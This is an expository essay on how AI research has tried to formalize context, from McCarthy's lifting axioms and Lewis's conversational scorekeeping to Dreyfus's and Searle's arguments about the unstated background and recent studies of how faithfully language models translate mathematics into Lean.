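The judge is Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. Without the contexts, a program that stored both facts could conclude that a detective had been a judge. With them, it can answer that Holmes had no wives in the stories and one in legal history. A question can also have no answer in a given context. In the stories, the detective's mother has no maiden name, whereas the judge's mother had the maiden name Jackson, which would still be true if nobody alive remembered it.

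Contexts can also fix the sense of a word. Someone can say without contradiction that McCarthy is at Stanford University but not at Stanford today, because the first "at" means regular attendance and the second means physical presence. McCarthy assigned the two senses to two contexts, so at(jmc, Stanford) can be true in one and false in the other. This improves on his 1959 reply to Bar-Hillel, where the special sense of "at" appeared only in his explanation to the audience.

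McCarthy did not define a context. He wrote that he was taking an engineer's attitude, and he expected several notions of context to be useful, with no single correct one. *The Use of Situation Theory in Context Modeling* (Akman and Surav, 1997) reports his later remark that asking what a context is resembles asking what a group element is. Mathematicians define the rules for groups but leave the elements open, so they can be numbers, rotations or anything else that obeys the rules.

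### Carrying a fact from one context to another

A lifting axiom is a formula that relates what is true in one formal context to what is true in another. McCarthy illustrated lifting with the "blocks world", a toy domain of blocks on a table that AI researchers often used. One context, which he called above-theory, contains two general rules:

∀x ∀y (on(x, y) → above(x, y))

∀x ∀y ∀z ((above(x, y) ∧ above(y, z)) → above(x, z))

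A block is above whatever it is on, and above anything that object is above. These two general rules leave out time, which keeps them short. A robot that moves blocks needs to keep track of time, so its own context, c, uses formulas with a third place for the situation, meaning the state of the world at a moment. In c, on(A, B, S0) means that block A is on block B in situation S0. The two general rules do not apply to this formula as it stands, because their "on" has only two places.

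Three lifting axioms bridge the gap. Each situation s gets a context of its own, context-of(s), and ↔ means "if and only if":

- The "on" axiom: ∀x ∀y ∀s (on(x, y, s) ↔ ist(context-of(s), on(x, y)))
- The "above" axiom: ∀x ∀y ∀s (above(x, y, s) ↔ ist(context-of(s), above(x, y)))
- The theory axiom: ∀p ∀s (ist(above-theory, p) → ist(context-of(s), p))

According to the theory axiom, whatever holds in above-theory holds in every situation, so the program can now derive from on(A, B, S0) that A is above B in S0.

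| Line | Context | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | on(A, B, S0) | Given |
| 2 | c | ist(context-of(S0), on(A, B)) | The "on" axiom, with A, B and S0 for x, y and s |
| 3 | context-of(S0) | on(A, B) | Enter the context of S0 |
| 4 | c | ist(context-of(S0), ∀x ∀y (on(x, y) → above(x, y))) | The theory axiom, with the first general rule for p |
| 5 | context-of(S0) | ∀x ∀y (on(x, y) → above(x, y)) | Enter the context of S0 |
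| 6 | context-of(S0) | above(A, B) | Lines 3 and 5 |
| 7 | c | ist(context-of(S0), above(A, B)) | Leave the context of S0 |
| 8 | c | above(A, B, S0) | The "above" axiom |

Entering a context is like saying "suppose that p" in an ordinary proof. Inside the context, the program may use p without qualification. When it leaves, it must reattach the context to its conclusions, just as someone who supposed p and derived q may assert only "if p, then q".

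The conclusion is trivial, but the method lets people write a simple theory once and use it inside larger ones. McCarthy imagined two databases of jet-engine prices, one at General Electric and one at the US Air Force, that make different assumptions about whether prices include spare parts and warranties. A program that compares them could treat each database as a context and lift both sets of prices into a third context, whose formulas state what each price includes.

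Lifting a statement from one context to another sometimes changes its wording. Akman and Surav repeat an example from R. V. Guha, who built contexts into the large knowledge base Cyc. Fred faces Chris and says, "I like that flower pot to your left." Chris moves, which puts the pot on his right, and asks Fred to repeat himself. Fred has to say "right" to convey the same thing. A program lifting his statement into the new context would make the same change to preserve the proposition.

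Many lifting rules also have exceptions. McCarthy's general rule for passing a fact from a special context to a broader one applies only if nothing is abnormal about that fact and those contexts. Such rules are nonmonotonic, meaning a program may withdraw a conclusion when it learns more. The blocks example has no exceptions. The harder question there is which logic permits the derivation, since the theory axiom substitutes a whole sentence for the variable p. McCarthy listed several systems that allow this, found drawbacks in all of them, and said he was more attached to the derivation than to any one logic.

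### Dropping an assumption

The most ambitious part of the proposal concerns a program's implicit beliefs. McCarthy regarded everything a program believes without qualification as true in an implicit outer context, c0. From p, the program may infer ist(c0, p), a statement about c0 made from a still wider context. He called this transcending the context. It only makes the sentences longer unless the wider context also relaxes an assumption of the old one, which is when it becomes useful.

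His example is gravity. The words "on" and "above" presuppose that things have weight, though neither rule in above-theory mentions it. People conceived of weightlessness long before space travel, but it wasn't easy. Jules Verne wrongly thought that travellers to the moon would feel the earth's pull until a certain point and then suddenly feel the moon's. A program that transcended its context could likewise turn "things have weight" from an unstated assumption into a formula and then consider cases where it is false.

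If this worked, a program's certainties could shift over time, as Wittgenstein thought people's do. But the program has to identify an assumption before it can drop it, and McCarthy called the question of when and how a system should transcend its context "entirely an open subject". He also thought the full method would need new mathematical logic, and he and Buvac repeated this four years later in *Formalizing Context (Expanded Notes)* (1997).

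McCarthy also saw that some contexts have no complete description. A small theory such as the one about blocks is "poor", meaning that a few lines can describe it completely. The context of a conversation is "rich", and he admitted that "we cannot list all the common assumptions of the participants". He did not think this defeated the project, because a formula can name a conversation and state something about it without describing it completely.

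McCarthy doubted that any language could contain what the philosopher W. V. Quine called "eternal sentences", whose truth does not vary with the occasion. He proposed a more modest aim for programs, relative decontextualization. When several contexts come up in a discussion, the program lifts everything into one context above them all, and goes no further. Someone who writes a report of a conversation does this by replacing "he" with a name and "today" with a date. If later readers do not share some remaining assumption, somebody can make that one explicit too. This is the strongest part of McCarthy's case, because people also get by without listing all their common assumptions. They can usually bring up the one that matters when a misunderstanding occurs.

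Finding that one assumption takes a different skill from recording it. In McCarthy's example, a surgeon says "Scalpel", which in context may amount to "Please give me the number 3 scalpel". His notation can store the longer sentence once somebody has worked it out, but working it out requires knowing the operation and the surgeon. He observed that human listeners use a principle of charity, choosing an interpretation on which the speaker makes sense, and he doubted that people would usually want computers to make assertions that need such charity.

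The notation also needs interpreting, because "true in a context" can mean different things. Hayes (2007), in *Context Mereology*, examined what it means when the context is a stretch of time. After a day of driving, a traveller might truthfully say, "On April 30 I was in seven states." It is then true on April 30 that the traveller is in Texas, and true that the traveller is in Mississippi, but never true that the traveller is in both. Here "true in" means true at some moment of the day, whereas in McCarthy's relation it means true throughout. Hayes proved that, given six axioms, a program can replace statements about truth in a context with ordinary logic about truth at points within it. One of the axioms is controversial because it rules out contradictions within a context, and people's beliefs and documents often contain them. Hayes thought the method suits times and places better than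 beliefs or texts.

### Keeping score in a conversation

Graeme Hirst, a computational linguist, objected to McCarthy that speakers and listeners construct a context as they talk, so no one can define it beforehand. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), the American philosopher David Lewis gave a formal theory of how that construction works, comparing a conversation to baseball. Seven numbers, including each team's runs, the inning and the outs, describe the state of a baseball game at any moment. The rules determine how each play changes the numbers and which plays are correct given them. Lewis held that a conversation also has a score, which includes what the speakers take for granted, how precisely they are talking, and which things are most salient (prominent in everyone's attention).

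One of David Lewis's rules is that "the cat" refers to the most salient cat. If a cat called Bruce is the most salient because he is running about the room, "the cat" refers to Bruce.

1. Bruce is the most salient cat, so "The cat is in the carton" is about Bruce.
2. The speaker mentions another cat, which lives with friends in New Zealand, and goes on talking about it. The New Zealand cat becomes the most salient.
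3. "The cat" now refers to the New Zealand cat, although Bruce is still in the room.
4. The speaker suddenly says, "The cat is going to pounce on you!" This makes sense only if "the cat" refers to Bruce, so Bruce becomes the most salient cat again.

Lewis called the principle behind the last step "accommodation". If a remark needs a certain score to be acceptable, the score tends to change to the one it needs. In baseball, by contrast, a batter who walks to first base after three balls does not change the count to four. Accommodation resembles the charity that McCarthy noticed in human listeners, and Lewis stated it as a rule, which holds only other things being equal and within limits he did not specify. His theory meets part of Hirst's objection because it explains in general terms how speakers change a context by speaking. But it gives no procedure for working out how salient each cat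 is, so a program that followed it would have to get that ranking from somewhere else.

Situation theory, which the logician Jon Barwise and the philosopher John Perry founded in the 1980s, starts from limited portions of the world, such as one particular thesis defence, and asks what information each one supports. The units of information are infons. For example,

⟨⟨advisor, Acker, Sullivan, 1⟩⟩

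means that Acker is Sullivan's advisor, and a 0 in the last place would mean that he is not. A situation supports an infon if the infon is true of it. In the example that Akman and Surav give, Sullivan is defending a master's thesis at an invented university where advisors usually sit on their students' juries. They write this regulation as a constraint:

S1 ⇒ S2 | B

S1 is the type of situation in which one person advises another, S2 is the type in which the advisor sits on the student's jury, and B is a set of background conditions. At this university, B includes the condition that the two are not relatives. Acker and Sullivan are not relatives, so the constraint applies, and it follows that Acker is on the jury.

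The letter B represents the background conditions in the formula, and a program doesn't have to verify all of them. It looks for evidence that one of them fails and proceeds if it finds none, which is close to how people behave. However, Barwise acknowledged that speakers may not know what the relevant conditions are, so what they know might not determine the exact content of a general statement. Akman and Surav's formula for the rule that birds fly illustrates the difficulty. It lists two background conditions, that air is present and that the bird is not a penguin, and leaves the rest as an ellipsis. Barwise had rejected as unworkable the idea of expanding a sentence until nothing in it depends on context.

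### Languages for a single game

Three dots do little harm if the activity is narrow enough. John Sowa, a computer scientist who has worked on knowledge representation, explains this in Wittgenstein's terms. A natural language serves every language-game that people can play with its words, whereas people design an artificial language for just one. Sowa's *Signs, Processes, and Language Games* illustrates the difference with the board games go and go-moku. In both, players take turns placing the same stones on vacant points of the same board. Only the scoring differs, so the same pattern of stones has a different meaning in each game. The meaning of a word also depends on the language-game. A person can support a tomato plant with a stick, a daughter with $10,000 a year, a father with an argument, or a bridge partner with a bid of three spades. Sowa suggests that each language-game could correspond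 to a microtheory, a small set of axioms about one subject, like the theory of "on" and "above".

This defence of logic also concedes a point to Wittgenstein by treating formal notation as he did, as a regular extension of ordinary language. Sowa (2006), in *A Dynamic Theory of Ontology*, adds that a precise formal statement may have no relation to what its author intended. People usually arrive at a precise specification through long discussion, trial and revision in ordinary language.

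Mathematical proof is the clearest success of formal notation. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a program writes a statement and a proof in a formal language, and a checker tests every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explained that this suits language models, which sometimes write nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model then tries again. The checker is a small program that people have verified, and a reader who trusts it does not need to trust whoever wrote the proof.

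Machines now write such proofs on a scale no human team has matched. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the company's language model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Because a computer has checked the proof, people need to read only the short statement of the theorem: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

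The same method works for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The properties are narrow. According to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they concern whether a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed check. The proofs cover 239 test programs and inputs below 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system. Such a proof rules out a whole class of attacks, but a library could satisfy the formula and still compute the wrong answer, because the formula does not specify what the library is for.

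### Whether the formula matches the sentence

The checker cannot verify that a formal statement means the same thing as the informal one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives two Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as the closed interval from 0 to 1, attains its maximum. One is correct, and the other leaves out the condition that the set is not empty. The English sentence does not mention this condition either, but the second Lean version is false without it, because the empty set counts as compact and a function on it has no values and so no maximum. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of the formal statements from a leading system had drifted in meaning in some way.

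Other results are better. *M2F* (2026) formalizes whole textbooks. In its textbook tests, a human expert compared every theorem statement used as a proof target with the source, and none needed a change.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues measured the problem in *Beyond Compilation* (2026), using 227 statements from four university textbooks. Each system translated the statements into Lean. A translation passed if Lean accepted it as well formed and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. The researchers' own system, a language model with access to search and to Lean's error messages, produced well-formed Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed. Human reviewers examined all 67 well-formed translations that failed and confirmed that 54 were wrong. Reviewers also graded a random sample of another system's translations, and the pass criterion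 agreed with their majority in 54 of 59 cases. Error messages helped the model write valid Lean much more than they helped it write the intended statement. Averaged over different sets of tools, they raised the share of well-formed translations by 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points were translations that failed the faithfulness test.

One translation fails because of a convention in Lean's mathematical library. The textbook states that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Readers assume that the matrices have inverses, but the library assigns an inverse to every matrix, using the zero matrix for those that have none. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translation but does not contain the identity. The formula closely resembles the sentence, and the three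 human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. Reviewers of the random sample also disagreed, with any two giving the same verdict in 76% to 91% of cases.

Newer models do much better. Zhang and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, and a language-model judge accepted 83% of the translations from each. Two language models then reviewed the 54 well-formed translations that the judge had rejected and found real errors in only 4. But the review had missed about one error in six when the researchers tested it against human labels, Opus helped grade its own translations, and nobody reviewed the accepted ones. Still, faulty translation now seems to be a shrinking problem for textbook mathematics. This gives the logical position only limited support, because the models learned from text and no formal theory of context guided them.

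Context remains hard to capture in logic. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) had four experts compare 460 informal statements with Lean versions phrase by phrase, using the surrounding text and any unstated conventions. One textbook theorem is about a vector space, and the book explains earlier that the scalars may be real or complex numbers. A published Lean version allowed only complex ones. The version came from an expert-curated collection, and other experts later corrected it. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of eight models at locating such errors, found every error in only 34.3% of the faulty items.

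The researchers also removed the surrounding text and the stated conventions from 146 items. In 85 of these, the remaining material was not enough to determine whether the formal statement was faithful. The best model recognised this in 28.2% of the 85, and models often gave a definite verdict anyway, where a careful human reader would ask for the missing information.

A reader may have to search for the meaning of a formal theorem even when the whole text is available. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examines 201 main results from 173 mathematical projects that OpenAI had published with Lean proofs. In one manuscript, the claim is that a certain kind of two-dimensional shape exists. The main theorem in Lean consists of a name and a reference to a definition elsewhere, and its meaning depends on 24 of the 4,550 definitions and theorems behind it. None of the 24 requires the shape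 to be two-dimensional, so the checked theorem is weaker than the claim. OpenAI disclosed this omission in its notes. GPT-6 Astra had access to the entire project and still reported that the theorem and the claim matched.

Missing conditions are more common in software, where programmers often write no formal statement at all. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used an existing method to generate short programs with Claude Opus 4.7 in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. On one benchmark, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% did not state what the result should be, so the verifier had confirmed little more than that the program was well formed and would stop. Only 1.9% referred to a separate specification, though a program can state a meaningful condition without referring to one. The researchers also built a system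 that requires every program to have a specification, but 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on two other benchmarks.

They illustrate how a program can meet its specification and still be wrong with the task of finding the largest number in a list. Suppose the specification requires only that the result be zero or more. A program that always returns 0 then passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Anyone who knows what "largest" means can write a better specification, but the verifier cannot detect that this one is too weak.

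## The view that the shared background cannot be written down

A programmer who sees that "zero or more" is too weak a specification for "largest" is using knowledge that the formula leaves out. McCarthy thought that people could usually write such knowledge down once it mattered. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Hubert Dreyfus (1992) argued that most of what people rely on in such cases is not a set of facts, so adding facts to a program would never supply it. The book, first published in 1972, draws on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty and on Wittgenstein's later work.

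Dreyfus opposed the assumption that everyday understanding rests on a system of implicit beliefs that researchers only have to find and encode. He did not claim to have refuted it conclusively, and in a 1974 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, he reminded a reviewer that he had explicitly denied offering a proof that intelligent machines are impossible. He claimed that AI researchers kept failing at the same point, and he gave three arguments to explain why.

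### Rules for choosing rules

One of his examples, which the philosopher Charles Taylor developed further, is betting on horses. The racing form lists each horse's age, jockey and past performance. A bettor who reads in the obituaries that a jockey's mother died yesterday may bet against the form. A program might store the general fact that people often do less than their best after a death in the family, but nobody would think to file that fact under horse racing, since it bears on many other things. If the program looked up everything connected with jockeys, men and horses, it would retrieve irrelevant facts, such as facts about centaurs, and if it checked every stored fact for a possible effect on the race, it would never finish.

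Dreyfus generalised the example into a regress:

1. A program has to select the relevant facts from everything it has stored.
2. Which facts are relevant depends on the situation, so the program must first recognise the situation.
3. It can recognise a situation only by its features. Any feature, such as the number of people in the room or the day of the week, might matter in some situation, so the program must select the relevant features.
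4. Which features are relevant depends on a broader situation, which the program must recognise in the same way.
5. Either this continues for ever, or there is a broadest situation that the program does not need to recognise.

He thought people avoid the regress because they are already in the broadest situation, human life, and never have to identify it by its features, whereas a computer is outside that situation and has no way into it. He considered whether a machine could start as a baby does, with a few fixed responses to things like smiles, and learn the rest. He called this a possible way out of the regress but objected that nobody in AI was trying it and nobody could explain how fixed responses grow into flexible ones.

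The regress resembles Wittgenstein's point that any explanation of a rule may need explaining in turn. Dreyfus noted that Wittgenstein and AI researchers agree that at some level people or machines just apply a rule. For Wittgenstein, that level depends on what people are trying to do, whereas for a programmer it is a fixed signal, such as a hole in a punched card, to which the machine always responds in the same way.

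Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Dreyfus then taught, replied to an early version of these arguments. Dreyfus had written that a word's meaning depends on its context and the context on the words, so that every word must be settled before any word can be. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, compared this to a pair of equations:

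x + y = 101

x − y = 99

Neither unknown can be found before the other, but adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Papert also described a program by Adolfo Guzman that picked out separate objects in a line drawing. The program relied on places where one edge runs into another to form a T. A single T does not show which region is the object and which is the background, but the program combined many of them into one interpretation of the scene.

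This answers the circularity objection, because a program can work out the meaning of the words and the context together. It is a weaker answer to the regress objection, because whoever writes the two equations has already decided which quantities matter and how they are related, which is the hard part of the betting example.

Papert complained more broadly that Dreyfus treated his own failure to think of a method as evidence that no method exists. For instance, when Dreyfus imagined a computer looking for something, he imagined it going through a list item by item. Papert also accused him of exaggerating what people can do. Human bettors miss obituaries too, and Dreyfus granted that they are not omniscient. He claimed only that they can see the relevance of such a fact if they come across it. A program could meet that standard by judging each piece of news as it arrived, without searching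 everything it has stored.

The best evidence for the regress was that programs of the time took longer to find what they needed with each added fact, whereas a person recalls relevant knowledge more easily the more they know about a situation. Douglas Lenat, who led the Cyc project to encode common sense, proposed adding knowledge about which knowledge to use. Dreyfus answered that such rules were just more facts to search. The slowdown shows that a method of storage was failing, but slow progress can mean either that a problem is hard or that it is insoluble. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, wrote that his own programme had seemed difficult when he proposed it in 1958, so he had always expected AI to be a difficult scientific problem.

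### What the expert knows

The regress argument leaves open the possibility that the background consists of facts that are merely hard to search. Dreyfus also argued that it does not consist of facts:

1. The background is largely know-how, meaning skill in dealing with things and people.
2. People often begin to learn a skill by following rules about features that a beginner can identify.
3. With experience they stop using the rules and respond directly to whole situations.
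4. There is no reason to suppose that they still follow the rules unconsciously.
5. Facts and rules therefore do not describe what a skilled person has, and a program that contains only facts and rules lacks it.

The third step rests on an account of learning by his brother Stuart, which the two men illustrated with chess.

| Stage | What the player goes by |
|---|---|
| Beginner | Strict rules about features such as control of the centre and the balance of material |
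| Advanced beginner | Aspects that depend on the position, such as weakness on the king's side |
| Competent player | A goal, and whatever in the position bears on it |
| Proficient player | The significance of the whole position, for example that White must attack on the king's side |
| Expert | The right move, which comes to mind almost at once |

Grandmasters check the consequences of a move before they make it, but according to the Dreyfus brothers they don't use rules to find it. Edward Feigenbaum, who developed rule-based expert systems, held that people who once learned a rule for tying their shoelaces must still be following it unconsciously. Hubert Dreyfus replied that this is like supposing that a cyclist who learned with training wheels is now using invisible ones.

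He thought social life works the same way. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described a society in which people exchange gifts, and in which someone who immediately returns an identical object insults the giver. The return gift has to be different and come later. People who grow up there know how much later without consulting a rule. Dreyfus added that someone who has mastered the custom can give a new kind of gift, one that no database of suitable gifts could have contained, on a new kind of occasion, and that others will recognise afterwards that it was exactly right.

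The stages describe what playing chess feels like, and Papert objected to this kind of evidence. A clear blue sky does not look like a mosaic, even though the eye takes it in through separate cells. Likewise, being human may involve running a program even if it does not feel that way. The training wheels comparison shows that a rule may disappear once someone has learned a skill, but it does not show that the brain stops computing.

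Papert's strongest example was a sealed computer that sorts cubes into two stacks. An observer who cannot see the program tries to work out its criterion and finds only descriptions that are roughly right. One is that the program checks for nine visible edges, but it might still recognise a block when it detects only six, and might check again when it detects four. Papert imagined the observer concluding that "computers cannot be simulated by programs". The machine does run a program, but its steps are low-level instructions that do not refer to edges. Likewise, people may be unable to state how they recognise something even though a definite process in the brain does it.

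Papert made the same reply about family resemblance. Dreyfus had claimed that people can recognise members of a family who share no "exactly similar" trait, and that a program working from a list of traits cannot. Papert asked what "exactly similar" meant. If two brothers' big noses must match exactly to count as a shared trait, then even two photographs of one man share no trait, and not even the crudest program requires such a match. If a rough match is enough, a program can detect one too. Dreyfus had added that people connect dissimilar faces through intermediate cases, and Papert pointed to a program by Thomas Evans that already found ways to transform one geometric figure into another. Papert granted that nobody had a good definition of the word "game", but denied that a program would need one to use the word about as well as people do.

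Dreyfus accepted some of the objections to this view. Alan Turing distinguished rules of conduct, which state what people should do, from laws of behaviour, which describe what they will do, and argued that the absence of complete rules does not show the absence of complete laws. Dreyfus accepted this as an answer to Wittgenstein's point that no rules settle the correct use of a word in advance. He also accepted that the nervous system obeys physics and that a digital computer could in principle simulate it. But such a computer would process information about cells and chemicals, whereas AI researchers hoped to process facts about chess, gifts and boxes. He doubted that the simulation was physically possible, citing a calculation that a computer the size of the earth, running for the earth's history, could process at most 10⁹³ bits. That limit rules out some exhaustive searches but is far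 above any estimate of what one brain does.

If his conclusion is right, nobody can state the background as facts and rules about the world, but a machine could still have it in some other form.

Dreyfus also thought that much of the background comes from having a body. His opponents in a television programme cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, yet she acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus replied that she had feelings, a body that people moved around in the world, and long experience of conversation. In *Embedded or embodied*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1996) accepted Dreyfus's arguments and predictions but found three faults in the book. Collins has long argued that cases like Madeleine's show how much of a community's know-how a person can pick up by talking with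 its members, which would make belonging to a society more important than having a full set of bodily skills.

### The pen in the James Bond film

Dreyfus agreed with Bar-Hillel that knowledge settles the sense of "pen", but he thought the example a poor one. If facts about sizes are enough, a program can be given some commonsense geometry, as Marvin Minsky of MIT proposed. Nor is the endless number of facts fatal, since a program can infer them as needed. Dreyfus changed the story to show that the facts depend on the situation:

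1. In Little John's story, the relative sizes of boxes and pens show that the box is in a playpen.
2. If someone whispers "The box is in the pen" in a James Bond film, the listener may well conclude that it is in a fountain pen. The usual sizes of boxes and pens are the same as before, but they no longer count against this reading.
3. The significance of a fact therefore depends on the situation.
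4. So does its relevance. In a talk on the history of ideas, "He follows Marx" is about Karl, and the follower's politics matter. If it is about Groucho, it matters where the follower is walking.
5. The situation may even determine what counts as a fact.
6. There are therefore no neutral facts from which a program could work out what the situation is.

For the fifth step he used McCarthy's formula at(I, home). A man in his backyard is at home although he is not in his house. He can also stand in the living room of a house he has bought without being at home, if he has not yet moved his furniture in. Whether he is at home depends on whether he owns or rents the place, on custom and on how he lives, so describing his physical location is not enough to determine it. Similarly, a person can write their name without signing anything.

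McCarthy's later notation could put the two senses of "at home" into separate contexts, but a program would still have to determine which context it was in. Dreyfus also described a remark that fits no sense prepared in advance. People discussing promising authors might say, "The idea is in the pen." A program with rules about which objects fit into which pens must reject the sentence or guess, while a listener notices that it is odd and understands it anyway.

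The examples do not fully support the sixth step. They show that some facts change their significance from one situation to another, but it does not follow that all facts do. Dreyfus wrote only that nobody had come up with facts that have the same relevance and significance everywhere. A program might also use the whisper and the spy film as evidence about the situation. Dreyfus would answer that these clues need interpreting too, but then the holism argument depends on the regress. Papert's equations apply again, because a program can use a tentative reading of either the clues or the situation to correct its reading of the other.

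In the letters in The New York Review of Books, Dreyfus also concluded that a machine cannot have only part of intelligence. Terry Winograd had written a program, SHRDLU, that followed English commands about simulated blocks. Dreyfus thought it succeeded because it cut language off from human life and turned conversation into a manageable game. Another MIT researcher had tried and failed to write a program that understood a single episode of a children's story. In Dreyfus's view, a machine that could discuss blocks but had no concept of giving or wanting was not even slightly intelligent. The reviewer, the philosopher Bernard Williams, found no convincing argument for this and asked how it would apply to simpler organisms, which behave intelligently without a human culture. The philosopher John Haugeland defended Dreyfus by suggesting that the brain might not be made of separate components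 with definite jobs, so understanding it might take a conceptual revolution like Galileo's. Williams did not rule that out, but he could not see whether it would prevent people from making an intelligent artefact.

### Literal meaning and breakdown

The American philosopher John Searle (1978), in *Literal meaning*, began a line of argument against the idea that a sentence has an ordinary meaning that needs no background. The argument uses everyday sentences, whereas a critic could treat pens in spy films as exceptions. Suppose a customer in a restaurant says, "Bring me a steak with fried potatoes." If the restaurant delivers the steak to the customer's house encased in concrete, it has not carried out the order, even though the customer did not mention concrete or the table and was not hinting or speaking figuratively. Verbs also depend on background. "Cut" is not ambiguous in "Bill cut the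 grass" and "Sally cut the cake", but someone who ran over a cake with a lawnmower would not have done what Sally did.

Anyone could extend the order to exclude concrete, but Searle argued that the list of such assumptions has no definite end, and that understanding each sentence on it requires further assumptions. He concluded that a sentence determines what would make it true, or what would fulfil it, only against a Background of assumptions and practices that are not part of its meaning. He later described the Background as a set of capacities that, unlike beliefs, are not about anything.

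One reply is that a restaurant order means the same thing whether or not the food arrives encased in concrete, and that knowledge of restaurants rules out the concrete. This matters to linguists who want to separate the meaning of a sentence from general knowledge, but it helps a machine very little, because a robot waiter would need that knowledge either way. Searle also traced the Background to the causal powers of biological brains, although he allowed that a machine made of other materials could think if it had equivalent powers. According to Ratcliffe, in *Realism, Biologism and 'The Background'*, Searle's arguments for the existence of the Background do not establish that it is biological.

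Winograd came to share many of Dreyfus's doubts and was the first to include Heidegger in his computer science courses. He and Fernando Flores wrote *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). In one of their examples, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another person answers that there is, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but doesn't help someone who is thirsty.

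Winograd and Flores explained the background through what they called breakdown. A carpenter who is hammering does not notice the hammer's weight and shape until something goes wrong, for example when the hammer turns out to be too heavy. Programmers mostly encode facts that past breakdowns have revealed, so a program is prepared for those breakdowns but may be unable to handle a new one. McCarthy likewise expected people to state an assumption when a misunderstanding revealed it. The two sides disagree about whether a program could notice the problem by itself.

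Winograd and Flores also held that people make commitments when they speak. A person who promises to deliver a steak can be held to the promise. On their view, a computer that prints the same words has promised nothing, and the people who built and run it are responsible for what it prints. Unlike the argument about breakdown, this argument does not depend on how much of the background a program contains.

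### Contexts that speakers make

Hirst (1997), in *Context as a Spurious Concept*, argued that for ordinary language there is often no finished context to encode. He compared "context" to "stressor", which means anything that causes stress. A traffic jam, a headache or the number 666 may stress one person and not another, so no one can tell whether something is a stressor by examining it alone. Similarly, something belongs to the context of an utterance only because it affects how somebody speaks or interprets. McCarthy had left contexts undefined, like the elements of a mathematical group, but still treated them as containers in which propositions are true. Hirst pointed out that mathematicians arrived at groups after noticing the same pattern in several kinds of number, and that nobody had made comparable observations about contexts.

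Speakers and listeners choose much of the context themselves. During his first presidential campaign, Ross Perot said that if the United States approved the free-trade agreement NAFTA, people would hear a "giant sucking sound" of jobs going to Mexico. Three years later, in an article about Martin Luther King, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson used the phrase for young people being drawn into prison. Jackson did not mention Perot, but the allusion made Perot's remark part of the context for any reader who caught it. Hirst also cited a study of Amharic, an Ethiopian language, in which a speaker may say only "Give me!" and leave the listener to guess what is wanted. Even if the speaker then names an object, the listener may suspect that the speaker really wants something else.

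A program can link two contexts only with an axiom that already exists, so it will have no axiom for a link that a speaker has just invented. Hirst examined a proposal by McCarthy's collaborator Saša Buvač for choosing the right sense of "bank" in "Vanja is getting money at a bank". The program finds an axiom that matches the other words in the sentence. This works only if each of those words has a single sense. Hirst thought changing "at" to "from" would be enough to make the method fail.

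He accepted that fixed contexts suit formal systems, such as McCarthy's databases of engine prices, and he did not oppose formal theories of language. He thought a formal theory should come almost last, after careful study of what contexts do, and he considered situation theory a promising candidate. His objection therefore applies to contexts that somebody writes in advance, but not to a system that builds a context from each conversation as it goes along. He saw statistical methods based on which words occur together as one attempt to do this.

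### Neural networks and what remains of the case

For years Dreyfus had no good answer to Newell and Simon's argument that intelligence must consist in manipulating symbols because nobody had a specific alternative. He and his brother once suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, but he later admitted that this was unconvincing. Neural networks were a better answer, because they learn responses from examples by adjusting the strengths of their connections, without being given rules about the subject. Dreyfus and Dreyfus opened their 1988 paper with Wittgenstein's 1948 remark that the nervous system may well contain no copy corresponding to a particular thought or memory.

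Their favourite case was NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud. Its trainers gave it a few pages of text and, for each string of seven characters, the correct pronunciation of the middle one. At first it produced noise, but after many hours of training, native speakers could easily understand it. Researchers then retrained it from different initial connection strengths and found no features that its inner units detected every time. Dreyfus took this as evidence that a system can have a skill without extracting a theory of it. One small network is weak evidence for such a general claim, but it does show that a computer can acquire know-how that nobody has put into rules.

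Dreyfus doubted that networks would generalise as people do. In a story he retold, the army trained a network to pick out photographs of a forest with tanks in it. It seemed to work, but the photographs with tanks had all been taken on a sunny day, and the network had learned to tell sunshine from cloud. The story may be a legend, but any set of examples does fit more than one rule, as Wittgenstein's pupil showed by writing 1004 after 1000. Dreyfus thought that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human concerns and something of the brain's structure. He thought the approach was "merely getting its deserved chance to fail".

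That prediction was wrong. Language models are neural networks without bodies, and they routinely choose the sense of "pen" that people choose. Dreyfus was also too pessimistic about reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error from a signal of success or failure. By 1992 such a program had learned to play backgammon as well as a good human tournament player by playing against itself. He objected that games come with a score, whereas in human affairs the programmer would have to write a rule for how good each action is. Developers of language models have since avoided writing such a rule by collecting people's judgements of a model's answers and training a network to predict them.

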